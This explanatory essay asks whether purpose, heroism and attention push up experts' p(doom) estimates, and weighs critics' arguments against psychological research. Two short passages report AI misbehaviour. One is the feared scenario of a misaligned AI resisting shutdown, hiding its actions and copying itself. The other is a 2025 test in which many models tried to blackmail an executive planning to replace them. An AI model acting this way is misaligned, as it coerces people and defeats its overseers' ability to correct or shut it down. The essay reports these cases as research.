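# Do Meaning, Heroism and Attention Bias High Estimates of AI Risk?

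## What is being said about the motives of people who fear AI?

AI pessimists are people who think there is roughly a one in ten chance or more that artificial intelligence will cause human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. Some hold senior posts at the companies that build the most capable systems, while others run small non-profit organisations that want development to stop. Critics dispute their reasons, and many also dispute their motives. The critics' argument from motives is that believing civilisation is at stake gives a person purpose, a heroic role, attention, status and sometimes funding, and that these rewards raise estimates of the risk above what the evidence supports. Most of these rewards are non-financial stakes, meaning things other than money, such as moral standing, that a person gets only by holding a belief or having others accept it.

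*Here's how AI could kill us all* (Scribner, 2026) describes two broad fears among pessimists. People might use very powerful AI to make biological weapons or wreck infrastructure, or they might lose control of the AI itself. They could lose control because companies train AI systems rather than writing them line by line, and nobody yet knows how to guarantee that a trained system has the goals its makers intended. Researchers call this problem alignment. A system with some other goal would have a reason to resist a shutdown, since it couldn't achieve that goal if it wasn't running. If it could also hide what it was doing, copy itself and help to design more capable successors, people might not notice in time to stop it. The pessimists worry most about superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms people at nearly every mental task.

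### What p(doom) measures

P(doom), short for "probability of doom", is a person's stated probability that AI will cause extinction or a comparable catastrophe. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) notes that there is no standard way to arrive at the number, and that each person combines private judgements about how soon advanced AI will come, how hard alignment will be and how well governments will cope. In *Stop trusting the extinction math*, Shendruk (2026) contrasts it with the odds of dying in a plane crash, which rest on a century of safety data, and calls p(doom) "a hunch with a percent sign". In August 2026, Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate whose work underlies modern AI, put the figure at 10–20% but also said, in remarks that Scribner quotes, that anyone who estimates such probabilities is "really just making a wild guess".

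Two people who give the same p(doom), or probability of AI catastrophe, may be estimating different things. Some mean the death of every human being, while others mean the collapse of civilisation or a permanent loss of control over it. They may also have different dates and conditions in mind. Isaac King's *Stop talking about p(doom)* (2024) lists some possible readings, including that AI kills us within five to ten years, that it does so within 80 to 200 years, or that we die shortly after somebody builds superintelligence, if somebody does. For example, someone might be 95% sure that superintelligence would kill everyone and think there is a 55% chance that somebody builds it within ten years. Leaving aside other routes to extinction, her ten-year figure is 0.95 × 0.55, or about 52%, so she could truthfully give her p(doom) as either 95% or 52%.

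Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and is among the most pessimistic people in the field, dislikes the term "p(doom)". In a thread reproduced in the LessWrong post *Yudkowsky on "Don't use p(doom)"*, he objects that the probability depends on what people do about the danger, that people with the same number "may have wildly different models", and that the number functions socially as "some sort of weird astrological sign". He would rather ask people what minimum policy they think would prevent extinction.

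The psychologist Philip Tetlock made forecasters accountable by tying each forecast to something measurable, setting a deadline and waiting. Harford (2026) observes in *The problem with P(doom)* that this works less well when the forecast is the death of all humans. Survival wouldn't settle much either, because someone who gives a 10% chance of extinction within a decade also gives a 90% chance of survival. Tetlock is now involved in a project whose AI forecasters also predict smaller disasters, which people can observe and learn from. These forecasters put the chance that AI kills something like a billion people by 2050 below 5%. Nobody has a track record of predicting extinction, so the public must, as Shendruk puts it, "trust the source, not the method". It is then natural to ask what the source stands to gain, and the same question applies to people who give low estimates.

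### The current spread of estimates

The estimate that did most to bring p(doom) into the news came from Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, the developer of Claude. He posted it in September 2026 in reply to a colleague's public resignation, and added that the company did "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence" (Stanciuc, 2026, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*). The following month Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, gave a higher estimate (Gioino, 2026, *Ex–Google engineer Nate Soares hasn't added to his 401(k) in a decade*). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave his estimate earlier, and *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes it.

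| Who | Estimate | Of what | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roman Yampolskiy, AI safety scientist | 99.99% | "doom", no date | Scribner |
| Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI | above 95% | extinction, no date | Shendruk |
| Dan Hendrycks, Center for AI Safety | above 80% | extinction, no date | Shendruk |
| Nate Soares, MIRI | better than even | humanity has less than ten years left | Gioino |
| Elon Musk, SpaceX | around 20% | "doom", no date | Scribner |
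| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | 10–25% | catastrophe on the scale of civilisation | *The three main doctrines* |
| Geoffrey Hinton | 10–20% | "doom", no date | Scribner |
| Evan Hubinger, Anthropic | above 10% | AI kills all humans within a decade | Stanciuc |
| Yann LeCun, AMI Labs | "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust" | "doom", no date | Scribner |

These rows are not strictly comparable. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares are nearly certain of extinction if someone builds superhuman AI. Because that estimate is conditional, Soares can hold it and still give humanity a chance, though less than even, of lasting ten years. Amodei's range covers much more than the risk of extinction by a rogue AI, because it combines the risk from the models with the risk from what "people, organizations, nation states" do.

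People's estimates also change over time. Hendrycks's went from 20% in 2021 to 80% two years later. Hinton has given two answers: more than 50% as his own impression, and 10–20% once he takes other people's opinions into account. *The three main doctrines* can therefore list him at 50% without contradicting the table. Paul Christiano, who once ran a safety team at OpenAI, said in 2023 that there was about a 50% chance of humanity irreversibly spoiling its future within ten years of building powerful AI. In September 2026 he expressed his worry in words rather than a number, saying he now sees "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term" (Chivers, 2026, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*).

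### From the companies to the people who warn

When Hubinger's post made headlines, people first suspected the industry of self-interest. Ball, in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, describes extinction by AI as a story that the industry has imposed on everyone else. Shendruk thinks it "a safe bet that someone's benefiting from the hype", because a public that worries about the end of the world worries less about deepfake fraud and about who is making money from it. *Why They Disagree* (2025) collected arguments from people who debate AI risk, including the claim that fear of doom can be used to control regulation. Even the researcher whose resignation prompted Hubinger's reply was accused of a marketing stunt, although he insisted that his warning was not one. Solnit (2026), in *Yes They Want to Kill Us*, suggests that people found this accusation plausible because destructive power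 is a form of power, and power excites people. A warning that a product might end the world also implies that the product is powerful.

That critique concerns firms with something to sell. It fits Soares and Yudkowsky badly, since they want nobody to build the product. Hubinger is a harder case because he draws a salary from Anthropic, but he has also said publicly that the company has no plan for preventing a catastrophe, which is an odd way to promote it. A critic who suspects people like these of self-interest needs a different account of what they gain. According to the argument from motives, people who sound the alarm gain things like purpose and esteem rather than revenue.

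### The argument in four steps

1. The belief that AI threatens civilisation supplies a reward to the person who holds it.
2. People who want the reward drift toward the belief, or the field attracts people who already hold it.
3. Their estimates therefore exceed what the evidence supports.
4. Other people should therefore lower their own estimates.

Any one of these claims could be false even if the others are true. The first seems easy to accept. Harford lists attention and reputation among the ordinary reasons for making predictions, and gives the example of Roger Babson, an early economic forecaster whose methods worked poorly but who prospered by advertising the forecasts that happened to be right. But the argument also requires higher estimates to bring greater rewards, and it isn't obvious that they do. The mathematician Timothy Gowers, in *How worried should we be about extinction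 risk from AI?* (2026), calculates that cutting the probability of extinction by 0.1 percentage points saves more than eight million lives in expectation. A researcher who puts the total risk at 1% and hopes to remove a tenth of it is trying to save that many lives, so she doesn't need to believe the risk is 30% to feel a sense of purpose.

The second step is a claim about psychology. People can enjoy a reward without changing their beliefs to get it. Fire officers, for example, gain standing from fires but don't usually imagine them. Believing in extinction risk may also be unappealing. Gowers admits that part of him resisted thinking about it because he feared the moral responsibilities that might follow.

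The third step of the argument requires an independent estimate of what the evidence supports, which the argument itself can't supply. Suppose the right figure is 20%, and a researcher who started at 1% raises her estimate because she wants AI to be dangerous. Her bias has then moved her closer to the truth. Critics' two complaints about p(doom), that the numbers have no basis in evidence and that the high ones are inflated, are also hard to reconcile. A critic who makes the first complaint can fairly say that nobody is entitled to any figure, high or low, but to make the second she needs a figure of her own and has to explain where it came from.

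Whether the fourth step holds depends on how the listener reached his estimate. If he took it on trust from pessimists, he has reason to correct for their motives, but he has much less to correct if he read the arguments and judged them for himself. He also risks correcting twice. Hinton's 10–20% already includes a large allowance for people who disagree with him, so a listener who lowers it again for overconfidence is partly repeating Hinton's adjustment. Discounting a warning, however heavily, only returns the listener to what he would have thought without it. Treating the motive as a disproof is the genetic fallacy, the mistake of judging whether a belief is true by its origin.

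### Four ways to arrive at 30%

Critics who talk about motives often treat four different things as one: lying, motivated reasoning, a selection effect, and a group that rewards its members for expressing alarm. An invented example helps to separate them. Ruth, an AI safety researcher, tells a reporter that there is a 30% chance that AI will kill everyone within five years. Gowers remarks that this is not an extreme position in some circles.

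Ruth may be lying. She may privately put the risk at 5% and say 30% because 5% wouldn't get into the newspaper. If so, she would give reporters a higher number than she gives friends. Jacob Coxon, the researcher who resigned from Anthropic, alleges the opposite pattern. In the statement that Solnit quotes, he writes that many executives and senior researchers tone down their phrasing for the press and "express fear privately". The four-step argument also doesn't cover lying, because a liar hasn't drifted toward any belief.

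Ruth may instead be sincere but have fooled herself. Motivated reasoning means searching for and weighing evidence in a way that favours the conclusion one wants, usually without noticing. Suppose Ruth began at 10%, which is odds of 1 to 9, and over three years read two alarming results and two reassuring ones. Each alarming result should double her odds and each reassuring one should halve them, so a fair reader would end at 10% again. Ruth accepts both alarming results but discounts the reassuring ones after finding a flaw in each experiment. Her odds rise to 4 to 9, a probability of 31%. She sincerely believes this estimate and could defend each of her objections.

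In a third version of the story, Ruth already put the risk at 30% when she was studying something else, and she changed fields because of it. This is a selection effect, meaning that a group's views differ from other people's because of who joined. Imagine a thousand equally well-informed people, of whom 900 put the risk at 2% and 100 put it at 30%. Their average is just under 5%. If only the 100 go into AI safety, everyone a reporter meets there will say 30%, though nobody has changed their mind. Selection probably explains part of the gap in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), where people who came to a Harvard event on the subject gave a median of around 50% before it began, against 5% in an earlier survey of AI researchers. A listener would be wrong to treat such a group as a fair sample, but Ruth's own 30% may be as good as anyone's estimate. Real recruits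 also aren't always equally well informed, and some may have joined because they looked into the question harder than the people who stayed away.

Last, Ruth's colleagues may be pushing her estimate up. She feels the risk is "somewhere between 10% and 40%". When she says 30% at lunch, people nod, and when she says 10%, somebody asks whether she has read the latest results. After a while she always says 30%, and eventually she believes it. Colleagues who stay at 5% get fewer invitations. One commenter on *Yudkowsky on "Don't use p(doom)"* complains of this sort of sorting on both sides, with people at each end of the scale recommending that everyone ignore the other end. Ruth might well give a lower number on an anonymous form, or after a year in a laboratory where people laugh at 30%.

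## Who has made the charge, and what did they say?

Critics who have published the argument from motives seldom say which of these routes they mean. Maciej Cegłowski, a web developer, drew on several of them in a talk he gave in Zagreb in October 2016 and published that year on his site, Idle Words, as *Superintelligence*. He was answering a book of the same name by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Bostrom argued that a machine as intelligent as a person could quickly redesign itself to become far more intelligent, and would then be a mortal danger unless its makers had given it the right values.

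### Cegłowski's outside argument

Cegłowski first gave eleven reasons to doubt Bostrom's case on its merits, then offered an argument for people who still found it convincing. He imagined strangers in funny robes coming to your door to tell you that a UFO will arrive in two years. If you take the inside view, you weigh their reasons, and after an hour you may be unable to refute them. If you take the outside view, you notice the robes, the remote compound and the way they speak in unison, and you conclude that they're a cult. Cegłowski had a personal reason for trusting the outside view, because AI scenarios give him a feeling he remembers from his twenties. He used to drive home through the Vermont forest listening to a radio show about conspiracy theories, and sometimes he pulled over under a streetlight, convinced that a UFO was about to abduct him.

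Cegłowski took the outside view of AI risk by asking, "What kind of person does sincerely believing this stuff turn you into?" He thought it made people grandiose. Bostrom had described future populations so large that, if one teardrop stood for the happiness of a lifetime, their happiness would refill the oceans every second. Cegłowski called this a heavy thing to lay on a twenty-year-old developer, and compared it with the communist promise that daily life would improve once the world had been fixed. He also complained that "comic-book ethics", in which a few lone heroes save the world through technology and cleverness, had filled the industry with rich men who think they are Batman.

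Most of this is about how the belief affects people who already hold it. A programmer who didn't read Bostrom to feel like a hero could still become insufferable afterwards. Cegłowski also says that alarmists rely on "enormous numbers multiplied by tiny probabilities". This is hard to reconcile with the charge that their motives inflate p(doom), because by that arithmetic, as by Gowers's, even a small risk is enough to make the work feel important.

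In one passage, Cegłowski does describe a reward for moving toward the extreme. He said outlandish ideas earn credit among enthusiasts because they show the courage to follow a train of thought "all the way to the last station". Ruth's colleagues did something similar when they nodded at 30% and questioned 10%. But the person Cegłowski names is Ray Kurzweil, a futurist at Google who believes he will never die. Kurzweil is an optimist about AI, so his career is poor evidence that people are rewarded for being alarmed about it.

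MIRI's *Response to Cegłowski on superintelligence* (2017) answered his points one by one. MIRI allowed that crazier ideas might make more headlines but doubted that they brought in more researchers or money, since researchers had engaged with Bostrom more than with Kurzweil. It also granted that people who started on the problem then might well develop a hero complex, but said that "with luck, in ten years it will just feel like normal research".

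MIRI mainly objected to the method. A useful argument works better against false claims than against true ones. You can call a man a clown whether he says that 2+2=4 or that 2+2=5, so the insult doesn't help anyone tell which sum is right. Showing that 2+2=5 implies 0=1 does help. MIRI thought that arguments from psychology would have led people to bet against the Wright brothers, and to dismiss the crop scientist Norman Borlaug if he had predicted that his work would save a billion lives.

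This is a good objection to Cegłowski's remarks about heroism. An AI safety researcher could feel heroic whether the true risk was 3% or 30%, so the feeling is weak evidence for either figure. But MIRI's remedy is to "wade into the messy inside-view arguments", and Cegłowski doubts that he can do that reliably. If good and bad arguments persuade him equally, his being persuaded is weak evidence that an argument is good. The weight a listener should give the outside view depends on how well he can judge the arguments himself, which will differ between a machine-learning researcher and someone who has read two articles.

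Cegłowski also compared AI risk to string theory, calling it "completely inaccessible to experiment given our current technology". MIRI agreed that the difficulty of testing predictions was "a huge problem". Both were talking about the technology of the time. Researchers can now test parts of the argument on real models, including whether a trained system might act against its operators to avoid a shutdown. In 2025, Anthropic researchers tested sixteen models from several companies in simulated firms. In one scenario, the model read emails revealing that an executive meant to replace it and was having an affair, and many of the models tried to blackmail him. The researchers had designed the scenario to leave the models few other options, and nobody can infer from it how a superintelligence would behave.

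### Andreessen's Baptists and bootleggers

In June 2023 the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen published *Why AI Will Save the World* (Andreessen, 2023), an essay against AI "doomers". Gordon (2023), in *'Don't let the thought police suppress A.I.,' argues Marc Andreessen*, called it a manifesto of almost 7,000 words. Andreessen borrowed his central scheme from economists who study reform movements. When the United States banned alcohol in the 1920s, Baptists, who sincerely thought drink was ruining society, supported the ban, and bootleggers got rich by selling drink illegally. In his analogy, the Baptists of AI are people who believe in the danger ("strap them to a polygraph, they really mean it"), and the bootleggers are chief executives who would make more money if regulation protected them from start-ups and open-source competitors.

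Andreessen thinks the bootleggers usually win. After the 2008 financial crisis, reformers wanted to break up the banks that were "too big to fail", but he says the banks co-opted the resulting law and are now much larger. He adds that this can happen "even when the Baptists are right". The distinction between Baptists and bootleggers is therefore a reason to examine who would profit from AI regulation, but it has no bearing on the size of the risk.

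He then writes that impugning motives isn't enough and promises to consider the arguments on their merits. A few paragraphs later, he says the fear of extinction is so unscientific and extreme that he will do something he normally wouldn't and "question their motives as well", and he suggests three possible motives.

The first charge is that people who build AI and warn about it are dramatising their own importance. Andreessen quotes the mathematician John von Neumann on Robert Oppenheimer, who led the laboratory that built the atomic bomb and later agonised over it: "Some people confess guilt to claim credit for the sin." That motive would explain why some people who warn about AI go on building and funding it, and Andreessen tells readers to watch what they do. But a researcher who puts the risk at 20% and expects rivals to continue without her might also stay because she hopes to reduce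 that risk. Oppenheimer is also an odd example, because even if he took some pride in his guilt, the weapon he felt guilty about really was dangerous.

The second motive is pay. Andreessen says that there is a whole profession of AI safety experts, ethicists and risk researchers who are "paid to be doomers", and that listeners should treat their statements accordingly. This blurs his own scheme, because a person can be paid and still be sincere. Alan Jacobs, a writer who annotated the essay, followed one of the links behind the accusation. It led to researchers who already worked at Stanford and had studied AI's effects, finding many benefits and some causes for concern. He calls Andreessen's description of them "a plain old lie". One bad example doesn't clear a whole profession, but Andreessen gives no evidence that these people would earn less if they were less alarmed.

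Third, he suggests that AI risk has become a cult whose members have "whipped themselves into a frenzy", and he supports this by inserting AI terms into Wikipedia's definition of an apocalyptic movement. More broadly, he regards the fear as a moral panic of the kind that has greeted every important technology, and he cites Pessimists Archive, a collection of past scares. Jacobs asks where in the archive to find the people who correctly predicted harm. If it leaves them out, the collection would make any warning look foolish.

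Dwarkesh Patel, who hosts an interview podcast, replied a week later in *Contra Marc Andreessen on AI*. He objected that Andreessen questions people's motives instead of answering their argument, and called it "obviously false" that people will completely control any system they build. Jacobs makes the same complaint about motives, though he sees no plausible way for AI to kill everyone. He points out that telling people they are in a cult doesn't address whether AI will kill us all. *Savoring the AI Meal Without Being Eaten*, a reply from Point Nine, another venture capital firm, agreed "100%" with Andreessen's list of AI's benefits but objected to what came after it. Disconnect, a technology blog, pointed to Andreessen's investments and said sarcastically that he had "no ulterior motives".

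The complaint is slightly unfair, because Andreessen does offer an argument. He says that AI is mathematics and code which people own and control, and that it isn't alive, so it can no more want something than a toaster can. But the pessimists expect training to produce systems that pursue objectives, not systems that are alive, and a chess program pursues checkmate without being alive. Andreessen makes a stronger point when he asks what observation would falsify their view, but that is a reason to ask them for better predictions, not to guess at their motives.

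### Ng on praise and consistency

In his 2024 Halloween letter, *The Psychology of AI Doom*, the machine-learning researcher Andrew Ng described how a reward might change what someone says. The letter appeared in The Batch, the newsletter of DeepLearning.AI, the education company he founded. He begins with the incentives of businesses and politicians. He says large companies want regulation that burdens their competitors, and some entrepreneurs impress investors by calling their product dangerous. Fear is also cheap publicity, and it lets a firm or a legislator "play savior". People could respond to all of these incentives by lying.

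Ng has also seen individuals make mild statements about the dangers of AI, get a little attention or praise, and become more alarmist over time. Once they have made a few such statements, they feel obliged to stay consistent with them, a tendency psychologists call commitment and consistency bias.

Praise raises an estimate only if audiences reward large warnings more than small ones. Consistency alone would keep the estimate where it was, and would do the same to an optimist's estimate. Together, they raise the estimate when people applaud and keep it from falling when the applause stops or reassuring evidence comes in.

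Ng's evidence for this is his own observation, and he names nobody. The technology was also changing while he watched. The steep rise in Hendrycks's estimate between 2021 and 2023 is what Ng would predict, but ChatGPT and GPT-4 came out in between, and someone who was simply reacting to the news might have moved just as far. To tell these explanations apart, we would need to know whether people without an audience changed their minds as much over the same period, or whether people who had been praised for alarm refused to lower their estimates after a reassuring result.

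Ng himself concedes that the motives behind any specific person's actions are "hard to guess", so he would rather argue about the effects of particular policies, and he thinks arguments on the substance should carry the most weight. He also discloses his own interest as a strong supporter of open-source AI. Even if he is right that praise has inflated some warnings, he doesn't show whose, so readers can't use his argument to correct any particular estimate. He also gives little argument in the letter that the warnings are inflated. He assumes that the dangers are unrealistic and tries to explain why well-informed people worry about such "unrealistic dangers".

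### Taylor on timelines

People much closer to the pessimists have made similar arguments. In 2019 Jessica Taylor, an AI researcher who had worked at MIRI, wrote an essay that called short AI timelines a "scam". A timeline is a forecast of when artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do most of what people can do, will arrive. Timelines aren't the same as p(doom), but they affect it, because someone who expects AGI soon expects less time to solve alignment. A p(doom) estimate with a ten-year deadline, like Hubinger's, also depends heavily on whether AGI arrives in that time.

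Taylor thought money was one source of distortion, because people who promise more, sooner, get more funding. The founder of the Human Brain Project predicted in 2009 that it would simulate a human brain within ten years. The European Union gave the project €1.3 billion, but it didn't produce the simulation. Taylor thought fear of rivals was another source. People who believe a careless rival is about to build AGI can claim resources to build it first, and they have an excuse to discuss their plans in private, where critics can't check them. Taylor also objected to how the field treated Gary Marcus, a critic of the dominant approach to AI. Researchers told him to propose an alternative or take his complaints through the proper channels, and she argued that a field with such rules will go on believing whatever it already believes.

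Taylor's readers objected to the word "scam" because it suggests deliberate deceit, when much of what she described was unconscious. They also pointed to pressures toward longer timelines. Researchers who remembered earlier collapses in AI funding feared hype, and a distant date sounded more scientific. One reader thought Taylor could have written an equally persuasive essay alleging a bias toward long timelines, and that if so, nobody should change their mind because of the essay she did write. This is close to MIRI's point about the clown. Taylor answered that lawyers can argue for anything too, but courts still find some cases stronger than others.

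Taylor said that she would have written a very different essay, or none, if she had thought the technical arguments for AGI arriving soon had merit. Since then, events have supported the short forecasts more than she did. Six years later, one participant in the discussion admitted to having been far too sceptical about AI's practical impact, and said that the boosters, whatever their incentives, had been right that people were underrating it. Taylor may have been right about every incentive she described, but they only gave her a reason to suspect that forecasts were too short, and she needed the technical arguments to find out whether they were.

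### Brennan's interviews

The best evidence about heroism comes from Ozy Brennan's essay *Why Are There So Many Rationalist Cults?* (Asterisk magazine, 2025). The rationalists are a community that formed around Yudkowsky's writings on how to think clearly, and many of them expect AGI to cause human extinction unless people make a heroic effort to prevent it. Brennan, a rationalist, interviewed ten people connected with small fringe groups in the community, several of which had gone badly wrong. One, the Zizians, has been linked to six violent deaths. Another, Leverage Research, studied psychology until its members split into factions and fought each other with occult rituals.

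Brennan concludes that the stakes of AGI can produce "a dangerous sense of grandiosity". Someone who knew the Zizians said the belief gave them "a story in which they matter" and every action has great meaning. Brennan writes that members of both groups felt like some of the most important people who had ever lived, and that even guilt could be appealing because it showed they would sacrifice everything for their beliefs.

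The essay also gives evidence of how people come to believe. Yudkowsky's writings attract some readers who want an authority to perfect them and then give them a part in saving humanity. This is a selection effect, because the prospect of that reward draws them in. Isolation also contributes, since a newcomer who is introduced to four believers and kept away from critics will think everyone agrees. Taylor, whom Brennan interviewed, said that rationalists who distrust mainstream experts "do outsource their thinking to others, but not to the typical authorities".

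These groups are a poor basis for generalising about everyone who worries about AI, because Brennan chose to write about them for being unusual. One interviewee suspected that rationalists are no more dysfunctional than other people, only more interesting when they are. The feeling of heroism was also strongest where the work was vague. Brennan says that saving the world mostly involves filling out paperwork and making small changes to code, and that most rationalists adjust to this. One of them, Mike Blume, used to get himself out of bed by thinking that the future of the universe depended on his learning to program. He is now a programmer who donates to AI safety and global health charities. Brennan doesn't report anyone's p(doom), so we can't tell whether the people who felt most heroic also gave the highest estimates. Brennan also credits rationalists with being among the first to warn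 about AI, and doesn't accuse them of making the danger up.

### Which steps the critics support

The table sets the five critics against the four steps of the argument from motives.

| Critic | The belief brings a reward | The reward draws people to it | Estimates are too high | Listeners should lower theirs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cegłowski | Describes the industry he works in | One passage, on credit for outlandish ideas | Argues it separately, from the nature of intelligence | Yes, even if the arguments persuade them |
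| Andreessen | Asserts it | Asserts it, by comparison with cults | Argues it separately, from the nature of machines | Yes |
| Ng | Lists incentives | Reports what he has seen | Assumes it | Should judge the substance instead |
| Taylor (on timelines) | Gives cases of funding | Describes how the field treats critics | Relies on her own view of the technology | Yes |
| Brennan | Interviews | Interviews | Doesn't claim it | Only a general caution about long, abstract arguments |

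None of these critics uses motives to get from the second step to the third. Cegłowski's and Andreessen's claims about intelligence and machines would be just as strong if pessimists got no satisfaction, money or attention from their views. Ng and Taylor had already concluded that the fears or forecasts were wrong, and used motives to explain why informed people held them anyway. Brennan has the most evidence about what the belief does for people, but does not claim that it is false. None of the five compared people's estimates before and after they were rewarded, which would be necessary to show that the rewards had changed those estimates.

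## Can believing the world is at stake give a person meaning and a heroic role?

Brennan found people who felt important because they thought they were saving the world, but many of them belonged to groups that had gone badly wrong. The argument from motives works only if ordinary researchers also get a sense of purpose from believing the world is at stake, and get more of it when they estimate a higher risk. Psychologists have studied how other causes give people purpose, but not how AI risk does.

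### The need to matter

In *Significance-Quest Theory* (2022), Kruglanski, Molinario and colleagues argue that everyone wants to matter to the people whose respect they value. This wish grows stronger after a failure or humiliation, or when someone sees a chance to do something admirable. People then learn from a story which acts count as admirable, and a group confirms the story and honours those who live up to it. The same need can lead one person to enlist in the Marines and another to enter a beauty contest.

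Suppose Ruth, the invented researcher from earlier, has just failed to get a university job. She hears that AI may kill everyone and that technical work might prevent it, and she meets people who admire those who do the work. According to the theory, people earn more worth by serving a more important value, and few values are more important than the survival of the species. *The Quest for Significance Motivates Self-Sacrifice* supports the role of failure with one of its six studies, in which people who had failed at something important became more willing to sacrifice themselves for a cause than people who had failed at something trivial.

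The group also affects which opinions a person adopts. In an experiment that Kruglanski and colleagues describe, researchers frustrated some American adults as they pursued a goal. Everyone then read about the civil war in Syria, and half were told that college-educated Americans opposed military intervention, while the other half were told that they supported it. In both halves, the frustrated participants were more likely than the others to express the view they had read about. If opinions about AI work the same way, wanting to matter would pull Ruth toward 30% in an office where people give that estimate, but toward 2% in a laboratory where people laugh at 30%.

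### Studies of activists, voters and people looking for meaning

Jaśko, Szastok and colleagues (2019), in *Rebel with a cause*, studied 2,461 political activists in six samples, including feminists, environmentalists and members of a radical left-wing party. People who thought their cause more important were more willing to act for it, partly because acting for it made them feel significant. In one of the studies, Poles who had resisted the logging of a forest by camping there or chaining themselves to the machines reported more pride and meaning than those who had demonstrated or donated money. But this study compared what activists did, and doesn't show that believing the forest was in greater danger made them feel more significant. An AI researcher who resigned from a well-paid job in protest might feel the same pride and meaning with a p(doom) of 5%.

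*Motivational underpinnings of support for radical political leaders* (Grzymala-Moszczynska, Maj and colleagues, 2024) came closer to testing whether a bolder message brings a larger reward. It reports five studies with 2,154 people. In the last, an experiment, Polish voters read an invented news article that described their preferred party as either radical or moderate. Those who read the radical version thought the party's goals more important, felt more significant for supporting it and said they would sacrifice more. But they were not significantly more likely to do a task that would help the party, as Dolan (2025) notes in *Radical leaders inspire stronger devotion because they make followers feel significant*. Many readers of the moderate version also misremembered it as radical, so some people may see their party as bold because they already care about it. And a radical party promises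 its supporters a large change for the better, while a high p(doom) involves no such promise.

In *Searching for meaning is associated with costly prosociality*, Dakin, Laham and colleagues (2021) asked 370 Americans which of 17 kinds of help they had given in the past three months, from babysitting for free to donating an organ. People who were searching for meaning had given slightly more kinds of help. The correlation was 0.14, so the search accounts for about 2% of the differences between people. The researchers measured everything at one time, so they can't say which came first. Still, people who want meaning can find it by giving blood or moving a neighbour's furniture, without believing that the world is at stake.

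None of these studies sampled AI researchers or asked anyone for a probability. The participants were activists, voters and people paid about a dollar to answer online questionnaires, and much of the other research on significance concerns political violence. Bélanger, Gómez and colleagues (2026), in *An international tournament of risk factors for radical intentions*, surveyed 80 imprisoned jihadists and 10,407 people in 40 countries about their willingness to use violence. They tested the twelve strongest correlates from an earlier review, which include obsessive passion for a cause but not loss of significance. The studies make it plausible that an important cause gives people a sense of purpose, but they provide much less evidence about whether people exaggerate a danger to get it.

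### Heroic responsibility

Yudkowsky gave the community a heroic story in *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, a novel he published online between 2010 and 2015. In chapter 75, Harry tells Hermione that reporting the bullying of other girls to a teacher doesn't finish her job. He says she has a heroic responsibility, which means that "whatever happens, no matter what, it's always your fault". To him, neither following the rules nor trying your best is an excuse. The *Heroic Responsibility* page on LessWrong, the community's forum, defines it as the responsibility to get the job done no matter what, without shifting any of it on to others.

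A reader who accepts heroic responsibility can't leave AI to governments or companies, and a problem that everyone else is neglecting becomes hers to solve. Cegłowski had this sort of thing in mind when he complained about comic-book ethics. But Hermione's problem is bullying, and a nurse could take heroic responsibility for a ward without believing anything about extinction. People can learn from the idea how hard to work on a danger, but not how likely the danger is. It is also an unforgiving way to live, since every failure becomes your own fault.

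Not all of the forum's members accept the idea. One post is titled "Against responsibility", and another argues that heroic responsibility is morally neutral. Some members worry that the founders of AI companies use similar reasoning to justify racing to build the technology before somebody worse does. The head of an AI company and an activist who wants to shut it down can therefore both see themselves as heroes protecting the world from AI. Someone who expects AI to cure cancer can also feel heroic about building it, without fearing extinction.

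### The Secular Solstice in Berkeley

On 6 December 2025, nearly five hundred people filled a Berkeley music venue for Secular Solstice, the rationalists' winter holiday. The guest list included researchers from Google DeepMind, Anthropic and MIRI. Raymond Arnold, a web developer who helps run LessWrong, created the holiday in 2011 and returned to host this one because he thought it might be the last. Royster reports in *At Bay Area's Secular Solstice, Rationalists Grapple with AI Doomsday* that the lights dimmed as the speeches grew bleaker, until Arnold sat on the edge of the stage and said, "I don't think we're gonna make it." The lights slowly rose again as the songs turned defiant, and the evening closed with a song about people leaving Earth in the far future.

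Duncan (2026) retells this scene in *Sex, AI, and the Apocalypse*, a hostile essay about the rationalists, and says the evening supplied everything that religions traditionally do. The people there plainly got something from it. Amanda Luce, who had worried that an evening about AI would exclude newcomers, wrote afterwards, "That service was for us."

But people could enjoy the evening without sharing Arnold's pessimism. Anna Tchetchetkine, who works in policy at Google and helps direct the choir, told Royster that Solstice feels "like something sacred" to her, but also said, "I am not as doomy as Ray". In *Follow through on Bay Solstice* (2025), Arnold guessed that fewer than a quarter of the people there were as pessimistic as he was. Brennan had led the previous year's Solstice and made it about the daily lives of people who don't expect to shape the future. People who came for the singing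 and the company could have had both at that Solstice too.

Arnold's account also contains some evidence for the critics. Some people he describes as aspiring heroes worried about extinction had told him they were sad that Brennan's Solstice wasn't "for them". One person stayed away from Arnold's Solstice because it seemed unhealthy for people to gain status by being sad in front of everyone, and Arnold agreed this was a real concern. He had wanted a speaker to represent people who don't work on extinction risk, but couldn't find one.

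He also warned organisers against using a ritual with a "somewhat-hypnotic arc" to shape people's beliefs, and said it would be a bad mistake to repeat the extinction theme every year. Someone who depended on the fear for his sense of purpose would have less reason to give these warnings. Nobody recorded the audience's p(doom) before and after the ceremony, so we don't know whether it changed anyone's estimate.

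### A hero needs a danger she can reduce

Career advisers in the same circles encourage people to think about purpose in numbers. The non-profit 80,000 Hours has published an article called "How many lives does a doctor save?" Its list of recommended careers has put several kinds of AI safety work ahead of "other top paths" such as journalism and nuclear security. *We'll help you find a role that shapes the future*, also from 80,000 Hours, says the most pressing problems are the ones almost nobody is working on. Unlike a doctor, an AI safety researcher can't look at patients' records to judge how much she matters, so she has to use her p(doom).

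Suppose each researcher expects her career to lower the odds of extinction by one part in 100,000. The probability then falls by about 0.00001 × p × (1 − p), where p is her estimate of the risk before she starts. With 8.2 billion people alive, a researcher who puts the risk at 30% expects to save about 17,000 lives (8.2 billion × 0.00001 × 0.3 × 0.7).

| Her estimate of the risk | Lives she expects to save |
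|---|---|
| 0.1% | 82 |
| 1% | 812 |
| 10% | 7,380 |
| 30% | 17,220 |
| 50% | 20,500 |
| 90% | 7,380 |
| 99% | 812 |
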